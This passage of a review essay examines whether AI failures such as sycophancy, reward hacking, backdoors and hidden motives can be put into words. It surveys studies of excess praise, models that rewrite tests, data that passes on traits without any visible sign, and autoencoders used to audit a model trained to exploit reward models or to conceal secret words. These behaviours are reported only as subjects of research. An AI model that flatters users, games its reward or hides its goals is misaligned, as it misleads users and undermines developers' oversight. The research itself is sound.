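Other researchers define sycophancy differently. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms. In informational sycophancy, the system agrees with a false factual claim, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In cognitive sycophancy, it uncritically goes along with the user's opinions or interpretations. In affective sycophancy, it uncritically mirrors or reinforces the user's emotions. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test with three conditions, all of which must be met. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the reply must shift towards that cue; and the shift must reduce "epistemic integrity", which roughly means making the reply less accurate, critical or complete than it should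 be.

An example from Li and colleagues shows that these accounts can classify the same reply differently. A user complains that their advisor is overreacting and asks the model to confirm that a paper's introduction is clear enough for a top conference. A cautious reply says the introduction has several strengths but suggests checking whether it motivates the problem and anticipates reviewers' concerns. An agreeing reply says the advisor is probably too cautious and the introduction needs little more work. Li and colleagues label only the agreeing reply sycophantic. The other entries in the table are based on the most natural readings of the published definitions.

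| Account | Cautious reply | Agreeing reply |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Not sycophantic, because it keeps the necessary doubt | Sycophantic, because it drops a needed caveat |
| Du and colleagues | Probably not sycophantic, because it is not uncritical | Cognitive sycophancy |
| Ye and colleagues | Arguably implicit deference to the user's emotions, which experts do not reliably count | Explicit deference to the user's opinion |

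The cautious reply doesn't address the complaint about the advisor, opens with praise and gives its advice gently, which could be tact or reluctance to criticise. It is also unclear whether the praise is deserved, because the exchange leaves out the introduction. If the introduction is poor, "several strengths" is unfounded praise, which Li and colleagues list as one way a reply can shift towards the user.

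Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, show how much can depend on such facts. Warm congratulations for solving a simple sum may suit a five-year-old but not an engineer. They therefore score praise by how far it exceeds what the situation warrants:

Excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

The praise warranted rises with the quality of the user's contribution and falls with the user's expected ability. With its settings fitted to some of the researchers' own labels, the score separated excessive from acceptable praise in the remaining cases with an AUC of 0.919, compared with 0.700 for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. This counts against the family view for one kind of sycophancy, since excessive praise apparently has a common structure. But that structure is a relation between a reply, a person and a piece of work, so it can't be identified from the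 wording alone. It also covers only praise, which can occur without agreement. Earlier work cited by Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two are separable inside models.

AI judges also differ most over tactful or evasive replies. In one test in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), one judge labelled 6.67 per cent of a set of responses as sycophantic and another labelled 35.30 per cent of the same responses. The judges seemed to differ over non-committal answers, which neither endorse a false premise nor refute it. Part of the gap arose because the stricter judge sometimes marked an answer as both correct and in agreement with the error. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests AI tutors, finds that disagreement concentrates where empathy, hedging, partial concession and correction occur together. People might classify these replies differently from AI judges. *Sycophancy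 Claims about Language Models* (2025) reviews existing measures and finds none that records how people perceive the behaviour, although the word describes attempts to win human approval.

Li and colleagues offer the best reply to this view, because their test gives sycophancy a shared condition that politeness and genuine agreement lack. But that condition is itself a list. A reply meets it by falling materially short on at least one dimension "such as" factual grounding, scrutiny of premises, expression of uncertainty, consistency, correction or coverage of alternatives. If the list were closed, the criterion would be failure on at least one of six dimensions, which a family-resemblance category can satisfy. The words "such as" leave the list open, and Wittgenstein called it playing with words to present an open list of alternatives as a common feature.

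### Reward hacking

Developers cannot score a model on everything they want from it, so they train it to raise a substitute score, or proxy. The proxy may come from people's ratings, another model's judgements or automatic tests. Wang and colleagues define the gap between the two for any given output:

Proxy gap = true value − measured reward

Reward hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards outputs that earn a high measured reward while their true value falls. Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels by what the model exploits. It may exploit surface features, such as length or flattery, that raters tend to prefer. It may invent reasoning to accompany a guess, because the test checks only the final answer. It may exploit the blind spots of the judge that scores it. Or it may interfere with the scoring itself, for example by rewriting the tests its code is supposed to pass.

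A padded essay and a rewritten test file look almost nothing alike, but Wang and colleagues regard all such behaviours as different ways of exploiting the same gap between what training rewards and what developers want. This is a serious objection to the family view, because it gives reward hacking a common feature. Developers can use that feature, since they know which score they trained the model to raise. Outsiders can do less with it, because to recognise a new reward hack this way they would have to know both what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted instead. Similarly, the relatives in Wittgenstein's comparison share a descent, but nobody can see descent in a face. The list of visible forms is also likely to stay open, because each new task and scoring method offers new things to exploit.

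A result in Africa and Mani's *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) seems to measure this variety. Africa and Mani first trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, including sycophancy and reward hacking, then applied consistency training, which makes a model agree with itself across related prompts or repeated attempts. Reward hacking decreased in 63 per cent of runs, but sycophancy in only 25 per cent. They suspected that reward hacks are varied and fragile, while sycophancy is one stable habit that self-agreement reinforces.

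To check, they compared the answers of a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion to the same prompts. They measured the difference with the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as each becomes worse at predicting the other's answers. The divergence was about ten times as high for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise. The reward hacks ranged from repeating a question to inflate a count to guessing at the contents of tests.

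Africa and Mani call these answers "labels" because the answers served as targets for further training. Nobody had sorted them into categories, so the figure doesn't measure whether people agree on what reward hacking is. Divergence between two models is also different from variety within a category. It would be large if each model always used a single trick, but a different one, and zero if both used fifty tricks in the same proportions.

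Africa and Mani's comparison was also uneven. All the sycophancy prompts concerned the greatest common divisor of two numbers, such as whether a user was right that it is 14 for 56 and 21. The reward-hacking prompts covered several kinds of task, so their answers would probably have varied more anyway. The descriptions of the answers are therefore better evidence of variety than the factor of ten. The fragility of reward hacks may also depend on the model, since consistency training increased reward hacking in all ten runs at 70 billion parameters.

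### Agreement among coders

People who label misbehaviours sometimes hardly disagree, though they should disagree often if misbehaviours were hopelessly loose families. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several language models work together on a task. They sorted the failures into 14 modes in three categories, and report a kappa of 0.88 between people who labelled the same traces, or records of what a system did.

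Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders each mark a failure mode as present in 15 per cent of traces. If they did so at random, they would both mark it in 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2 per cent of traces, and both leave it unmarked in 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 per cent. They would therefore agree on roughly 74.5 per cent of traces by chance. If they actually agree on 94 per cent, kappa is (0.94 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.76. If they agree on 89 per cent, it is about 0.57. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to more than two coders.

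A kappa of 0.88 is therefore very high, but Cemri and colleagues reached it after three rounds, in each of which three annotators labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and changed the definitions. By the end, the annotators shared a set of definitions and had also argued over cases together, which would have taught them how to read those definitions. On new systems, kappa was still 0.79. Trained people can therefore apply the categories fairly consistently to new material, which is good evidence against the most extreme version of the family view.

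Sycophancy can produce similar figures. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), three of the researchers labelled 200 cases and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87 on whether an answer was sycophantic, but pairwise agreement fell to 0.35–0.46 on the type of drift. Narrower categories were harder to apply here. Li and colleagues had three annotators apply their test to 48 items and obtained an alpha of 0.67 for the final label. Agreement was higher on whether a reply had lost epistemic integrity (0.72) than on whether the user had given a cue (0.46), although the question about cues sounds simpler. If nearly every item contained a cue, chance agreement would have been high, and a few disagreements could have lowered alpha sharply.

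High agreement is compatible with a family-resemblance category, since people also agree that chess and patience are games. It also does not show that a short description would be enough for an outsider, because the coders had more to go on than the description. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested how well outsiders would do. Two of the researchers had judged whether the praise in 1,000 responses was excessive, with a kappa of 0.742. They then gave two teachers, each with more than 30 years of classroom experience, a definition of praise but no training in the method. The teachers' kappa was 0.581 with each other and averaged 0.454 with the researchers. This suggests that the teachers shared some sense of what excessive praise is, but that it differed somewhat from the researchers'. The teachers had no definition of "excessive", so a fuller description might have narrowed the gap.

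Researchers outside the group that made the multi-agent taxonomy have had a similar difficulty applying it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to three failures of AI forecasting systems. Two fit the taxonomy's categories, but the third, in which the agents settled on a midpoint, "does not map cleanly" to any one category. The paper assigns it to the nearest one, which it describes as agents reaching different interpretations of the same target. Cemri and colleagues call that category "information withholding".

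Cemri and colleagues also had a language model label traces, which gives a rough idea of how much a newcomer gains from seeing examples. Adding examples to the prompt raised the model's agreement with the human labels from 89 to 94 per cent, and kappa from 0.58 to 0.77.

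## The view that some failures follow patterns people have no words for

The examples in that prompt conveyed something that the written definitions left out. The writer may have failed to find the right words, or the words may not exist. Some researchers think that models pick up patterns for which no human language has a word.

### From different concepts to new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people who want to understand AI should coin new words, or neologisms. In their view, machines have concepts that people lack because people and machines divide up the world differently. Existing words stand for human concepts, so they can't convey these machine concepts precisely.

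Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. They illustrate it with a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. They suggest that the program had recognised a pattern that players had not thought of. However, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the internal workings of AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. A language model probably shares many more concepts with people, because it learns from human writing. Still, the premise requires only that some concepts are not shared, and one such concept could be enough to produce a failure.

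Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim make a weaker claim about existing words than their paper's title suggests. They concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but object that the description could be long and cumbersome. People who lacked the word "house" would have to describe one every time they mentioned it, and could not form words like "houseboat". Goodwin and Johnson-Laird's experiment with light switches supports this point. A three-page description would be too long for a failure report, even if it were clear.

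A new word makes a description shorter only for readers who know the word. Chess players can talk about "forks" and "pins" because they have seen many examples of each. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept this and say a useful new word should refer to something just beyond what the learner already understands. It should also be neither too exact nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to everything. Descriptions of failures involve the same trade-off between coverage and precision.

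They also see an advantage in new words where an old one nearly fits. When researchers found a unit in a network that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, they called it a "sentiment neuron", which suggests that the network's notion of sentiment is the human one. A new label would remind people that it may not be. Similarly, "sycophantic" suggests a motive, such as currying favour. A coined word would not, but it would mean nothing to readers until somebody explained it.

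### Asking a model what a new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried to teach new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and then asked it to explain them. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected examples of a behaviour, such as answering in one sentence, together with the model's ordinary answers to the same questions.
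2. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary. The word's embedding, or list of numbers, began as a copy of the embedding for an unrelated word, either "accurate" or "single".
3. After each question they added a request for an answer of the new kind ("Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap). They then adjusted the embedding until the model became more likely to produce the example and less likely to produce its ordinary answer. They changed nothing else in the model.
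4. They asked the model in English what the word meant, either by requesting synonyms or by putting twelve open questions to it. A larger model condensed the answers to the questions into one long description.
5. They put the synonym or the description into the prompt in place of the new word, and measured how much of the behaviour it produced. They call this step plug-in evaluation.

The score for a word or description is the share of the gap it closes between the model's ordinary behaviour and the examples:

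Share closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) ÷ (score of the examples − ordinary score)

In an early trial, Gemma offered "lack" as one synonym for the new word. Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the one-sentence examples averaged 1.2. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average to 15.8 sentences, closing 65 per cent of the gap. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model that had never encountered the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they look odd or unrelated to people but consistently cause the behaviour in models.

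The table shows the share of the gap closed for seven behaviours.

| Behaviour | Starting word | New word | Long description | Top synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | 36% | 39% | detailed, −6% |
| Short answers | accurate | 105% | 110% | exact, 36% |
| One-sentence answers | accurate | 98% | 98% | statement, 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | 103% | 32% | solitary, 2% |
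| Flattery | single | 103% | 100% | unmatched, 17% |
| Refusal | single | 95% | 76% | ineffective, 23% |
| Wrong answers | single | 103% | 127% | small, 14% |
| Average | | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions did almost as well as the new words, although the model had seen no description of any of these behaviours in training. This counts against the view that existing language often cannot describe a model's behaviour. But the researchers had chosen behaviours that people can already name, so the result does not show whether a model could describe a concept that people lack.

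Some of the odd synonyms may also have an ordinary explanation. "Exact" is close in meaning to "accurate", and "solitary", "unmatched" and "small" are fairly close to "single". The model may have been describing what remained of the starting word rather than what training had added. That would explain why most of these synonyms worked poorly, but it would not explain "lack", or why "lack" also worked on Gemini. But a person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that it should leave something out.

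Plug-in evaluation measures whether a description changes a model's behaviour, not whether it informs a reader. The long description for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. It scored 127 per cent, which means it produced answers that were rated even more wrong than the examples. A user who relied on this description would watch for gibberish and could overlook a fluent but false answer.

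Another experiment came closer to a concept that people cannot use. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word for answers that are more probable than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model. Gemma succeeded 67 per cent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 per cent with five examples in the prompt instead. The concept has an exact definition, but a person reading two answers would struggle to tell which one fitted it. Such a word would therefore be of little use in a failure report, although it would help people control a model.

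### Features of images that people do not see

Research on image classifiers offers older and more direct evidence of patterns that people don't recognize. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people notice no change, yet a classifier confidently gives it the wrong label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these errors come from patterns that help classify pictures correctly, though people can't make sense of them. Researchers had often treated the errors as flukes before then.

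"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that assigns a number to a picture x. Let the label y be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an adversary alters every picture slightly to make y × f(x) as low as possible. Suppose a faint texture has an average score of 0.5 on dogs and −0.5 on cats, so the average of y × f(x) is 0.5. If an invisible alteration can shift the score by 0.8, the adversary can lower the average to −0.3, and the texture then points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will learn such a texture as readily as it learns ears and tails.

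To show that these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each picture imperceptibly until a classifier assigned it to a different class, then gave it that class as its label. The resulting collection looked mislabelled to a person. A new classifier trained on it still correctly classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary photographs, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing.

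In a harder version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave every image in a given class the same wrong label. A classifier that learned from the visible contents would then have mislabelled nearly every ordinary photograph, but the new classifier labelled 43.7 per cent of them correctly. They concluded that as long as models rely on such features, people cannot expect explanations to be both meaningful to humans and faithful to the models.

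Some adversarial examples don't depend on a feature of this sort. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call these adversarial bugs, which are blind spots of one particular trained model. To identify them, they train four more copies of the model from different random starting points. If an alteration that changes the original model's output also changes the copies' outputs, it probably exploits a feature of the data. If it changes only the original's output, it is a bug.

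Bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues took altered pictures designed not to fool the copies and applied the small rotations, crops and colour changes used in the model's training. About 86 per cent of these pictures went back to their original label, compared with about 5 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples. They add that the two kinds probably lie on a continuous spectrum. A word for a bug would describe an accident of one training run that the next version of the model would probably not share.

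Some of the invisible features may also be describable. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that some of them respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur together with recognisable ones, and argues that these features may be easier to interpret than they seem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests two reasons why people miss such features, neither of which a new word would fix: their eyesight may not be sharp enough, or they may be unable to grasp a pattern spread over the whole image.

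Developers can make classifiers resist adversarial examples by training them on altered pictures, which discourages them from using fragile features. If this training also gave classifiers human categories, the mismatch would be a temporary defect. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers trained this way. They took two classifiers at a time and assigned each a different label, such as lion and race car. A search program then adjusted the input to an image generator until each classifier confidently gave the picture its assigned label. This produced 1,008 images. For each image, ten people chose between the two labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

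People agreed with a given classifier 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time on the images that targeted it. When they were certain of their choices, they agreed with it 48.0 to 52.6 per cent of the time. Those certain choices matched the majority verdict of the other viewers 92.6 to 93.5 per cent of the time.

The design accounts for part of this contrast. Everyone who chose between the two labels agreed with one of the targeted classifiers and disagreed with the other, so the average over all four had to be 50 per cent. A single classifier could still have scored higher. Reznik and colleagues calculate that one with human-like categories would have matched people's choices about 86 to 88 per cent of the time, but none of the four came close to that.

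Seventeen other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images give a fairer measure of the general gap. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Pairs of these classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2 per cent of the time, so the machines did not share an alternative way of sorting the images. This complicates the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and it means a vocabulary for one classifier's categories might be of little use for another's. Reznik and colleagues also did not try to put any classifier's categories into words, so their results show a mismatch with human categories but not that the mismatch cannot be described.

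### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A language model can acquire a trait from data in which no reader would see it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes picks cats, even though it was never given the instruction.

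Nief and colleagues found that the effect is real but easily lost. They used LoRA, a cheap form of training that leaves a model's original weights W₀ unchanged and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The matrices B and A hold the numbers that training adjusts, α controls the size of the correction, and the rank r limits its complexity. The trait usually passed most strongly at some middle rank and disappeared when training adjusted all the weights.

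The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, with a standard opening instruction that named the model as Qwen. When the test prompt contained the same instruction, 50.4 per cent of the student's answers mentioned wolves. Without it, 12.9 per cent did, not far above the 8.9 per cent baseline that Nief and colleagues report. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, but OpenAI does not publish the details of its training service, so outsiders cannot tell whether LoRA explains those results too.

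Subliminal learning shows that people can easily report a behaviour without being able to see its cause. A user can write that the model keeps bringing up wolves, mainly after a certain opening instruction. But nobody can see wolves in the numbers the model was trained on, so a developer who checked the data only by reading it would have approved all of it. Programs are better than readers at finding the cause. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues that traces the effect to places where the teacher and the student would have chosen different digits, and removes it by leaving those digits out of the training.

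### Turning activations into text

If reading a model's data and answers isn't enough, another possibility is to read its activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a system at Anthropic that converts activations into ordinary English. It has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to recover h. The training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

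Loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction(h)‖²

The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for texts from which the reconstructor recovers h more closely. To measure success, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the loss with the loss from guessing the average activation every time:

Variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ loss from guessing the average

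After preliminary training on summaries written by another model, the system explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. A value of 0.7 means the squared error is 30 per cent of what it would be if the system always guessed the average.

The system has helped trace at least one strange failure to a simple cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the message mentioned vodka, but the texts showed that the model had represented the user as a Russian speaker before it reached that word. It still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated a foreign-language request into English but left the answer in the original language.

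A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. This made it behave oddly in dozens of ways, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and an AI auditor had to find the motive behind the behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an article that accompanies the paper, auditors with the system succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data, while auditors without the system succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other tools for studying a model's internals.

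This is good evidence against the view that some failures follow patterns people have no words for, since behaviours with nothing visible in common turned out to have a short shared description. But most of the audits failed, even though this was a favourable case. The model had learned about the flaws of reward models from written documents, so the words for its motive were already in its training data.

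A related test also involved a hidden item that people already had words for. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that others had trained to conceal a secret word. They translated the difference between each model's activations and the original model's into text, and recovered the secret for most of the models.

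A text can also be wrong and still score well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the verbalizer's texts contain false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which barely changes during training. One text quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the input. Claims about the general theme are true more often than claims about details, and claims that recur at several points in a text are more reliable than those that appear once. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and check them by other means. The system is also slow because it generates up to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation.

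Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think the trouble lies in the training objective, which rewards a text for containing enough information to pick out an activation, whether or not it describes the activation truthfully. Similarly, "the professor by the window" can point everyone to the right person even if she is a student. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim in an explanation separately because a good reconstruction does not guarantee that every claim is true.

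Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth affects the score. Deleting true claims from a text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was noisy. Rewording the text or translating it into French did little harm, so the modules do not seem to use a hidden code. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have since reduced the number of false claims, but also found that long training can make the system worse at some auditing tasks.

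The 20 to 40 per cent of variance that the texts fail to recover could be due to the limit on length or the reconstructor's mistakes just as well as to information that has no words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". They mention models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. These models may be unable to name that input even when other techniques can detect it.

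### Teaching a concept without naming it

People can also learn a machine's concept without any description. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, treated a concept as a direction v in the space of AlphaZero's activations. They compared the moves that AlphaZero planned with inferior plans it had considered, and searched for a v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied this condition at every step:

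v · activation in the chosen plan ≥ v · activation in the inferior plan

The researchers then kept only the concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6 per cent. They dropped more than a quarter of the rest because those concepts didn't seem to distinguish AlphaZero's games from human ones well enough.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles illustrated which concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

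| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The total rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The numbers are small, and the new puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the grandmasters may only have learned to look for complicated, unnatural moves. The study did not include a comparison group that looked at AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, which could have ruled this out.

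Schut and colleagues struggle to name the concepts that the grandmasters may have learned. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify. For another, they admit that it is unclear exactly what the example positions have in common. This difficulty supports the claim that people lack words for some machine concepts. But if the grandmasters did learn these concepts, that counts against the idea that concepts without names are out of reach. The study offers little evidence about the many concepts that failed the teaching test, or about people who are not among the best in the world at the task.

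### Which failures may stay nameless

A failure is nameless only for now if people can learn to recognise it from enough cases. Someone can then coin a word for it and teach it, as chess teachers did with "fork", or a report can give examples instead of a description. Other failures seem nameless only because nobody has found the description yet. The answers in Russian seemed that way until the researchers found the faulty data, and the trigger for a backdoor may be a single phrase. Better tools for studying models should make both groups smaller.

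The failures most likely to remain unnamed depend on features that people can't recognise even after someone points them out, such as the invisible textures that some classifiers rely on or the probability that another model would assign to a sentence. People could invent words for these features, but readers couldn't check whether a new case had them, so the words wouldn't help anyone state a rule that people could apply. A report could still give a short, true warning that a classifier mislabels imperceptibly altered photographs, but readers would need a program to tell which photographs the warning applies to.

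## The view that many failures follow no fixed pattern

A classifier that relies on an invisible texture gives the same altered photograph the same wrong label every time. Language models are less regular because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If most failures were like this, no one could say which cases fail, because the same case would sometimes succeed. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the error of several models comes from this inconsistency. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

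### Bias and variance

A kitchen scale has bias if it always reads 50 grams too high, and variance if it gives a different weight each time for the same bag of flour. Statisticians usually measure both in models by training the same kind of model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead gave one trained model the same task repeatedly. In their study, bias is the distance between the model's average outcome and the right one, and variance is how widely individual outcomes spread around that average.

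Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = total variance over all questions ÷ total error over all questions

Error-incoherence is 0 if the model produces the same outcome on every attempt, and 1 if all its error comes from variation between attempts.

The simplest version uses squared error. On a four-option question, an answer becomes four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error of one attempt is the sum of the squared differences between its numbers and those of the right answer. Any wrong choice therefore has an error of 2. For example, if the right answer is A and the model chooses B, missing A adds 1 and choosing B adds 1.

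| Answers over many attempts | Average answer (A, B, C, D) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| A half the time, otherwise B | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last model gives the same wrong answer every time it errs, yet it scores higher than the model that scatters its answers over all three wrong options, because the score depends on both how often a model errs and how much its wrong answers vary. If a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability p and is otherwise right, its error is 2p and its bias² is 2p², so its error-incoherence is 1 − p. A model that picks B one time in ten therefore scores 0.90. If it spread the same number of mistakes evenly over B, C and D, it would score 0.93. When errors are rare, a high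 score doesn't show that the wrong answers differ from one another, and readers might still be able to learn from a report which wrong answer to expect.

### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU, SWE-bench (fixing bugs in real software) and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

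They collected at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three attempts for each, so some of the variance on these benchmarks may come from changes in the prompt rather than from chance. Most of their multiple-choice results use a version of the measure based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, but squared error gave broadly similar results.

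On every kind of task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have caused this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question, and found more error-incoherence in the longer half of attempts than in the shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate. So when a model reasons for unusually long on a question, a user has little extra reason to expect a mistake, but more reason to expect a different answer next time.

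*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a short argument may be able to make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can make a case for more. The correlation between long reasoning and inconsistency would then come from the questions rather than the models. This is a fair objection to the claim that long reasoning makes models inconsistent. It matters less for a failure report, which can use the correlation without explaining it.

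A larger reasoning budget reduced error-incoherence slightly, except with Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to the same question, known as ensembling, reduced it much more. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. But an agent cannot average an action it has already taken, such as sending a payment.

### Model size and newer models

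As Qwen3 models grew larger, they made fewer errors on MMLU questions in every difficulty group. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. When models imitated an optimiser, bias also fell faster than variance as model size increased.

Hägele and colleagues also include a survey that Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the team, published on a blog. Five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that the first group considered more intelligent seemed less coherent to the second. These results reflect the opinions of eleven people and are weak evidence of how any model behaves.

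An earlier study, *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found a different trend when it tested Qwen and Llama models of various sizes on short factual questions. An error counted as self-consistent if the model gave an equivalent wrong answer in all 15 random samples and in its single most likely response. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Short factual questions need little reasoning, so the result fits what Hägele and colleagues found for easy questions.

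Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. Tests of newer ones measure consistency in other ways, so they are not exact repeats. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, they score the task's consistency as follows:

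Outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task that an agent always completes or always fails scores 1 for consistency, and one that it completes four times out of five scores 0.36. Average consistency was low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This supports the claim that greater ability does not make behaviour more regular. However, as tasks became harder on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, consistency rose for some models and fell for others. The score also does not measure how an agent fails, so an agent that fails all five attempts at a task, each in a different way, still counts as perfectly consistent.

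A very small test is consistent with the finding about length. *ARIA* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to check the software in car displays. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, scenarios of one to three steps ended the same way in all five runs, while those of more than seven steps varied. The variation came from runs that stopped before reaching a verdict, and completed runs of the same scenario never gave conflicting verdicts.

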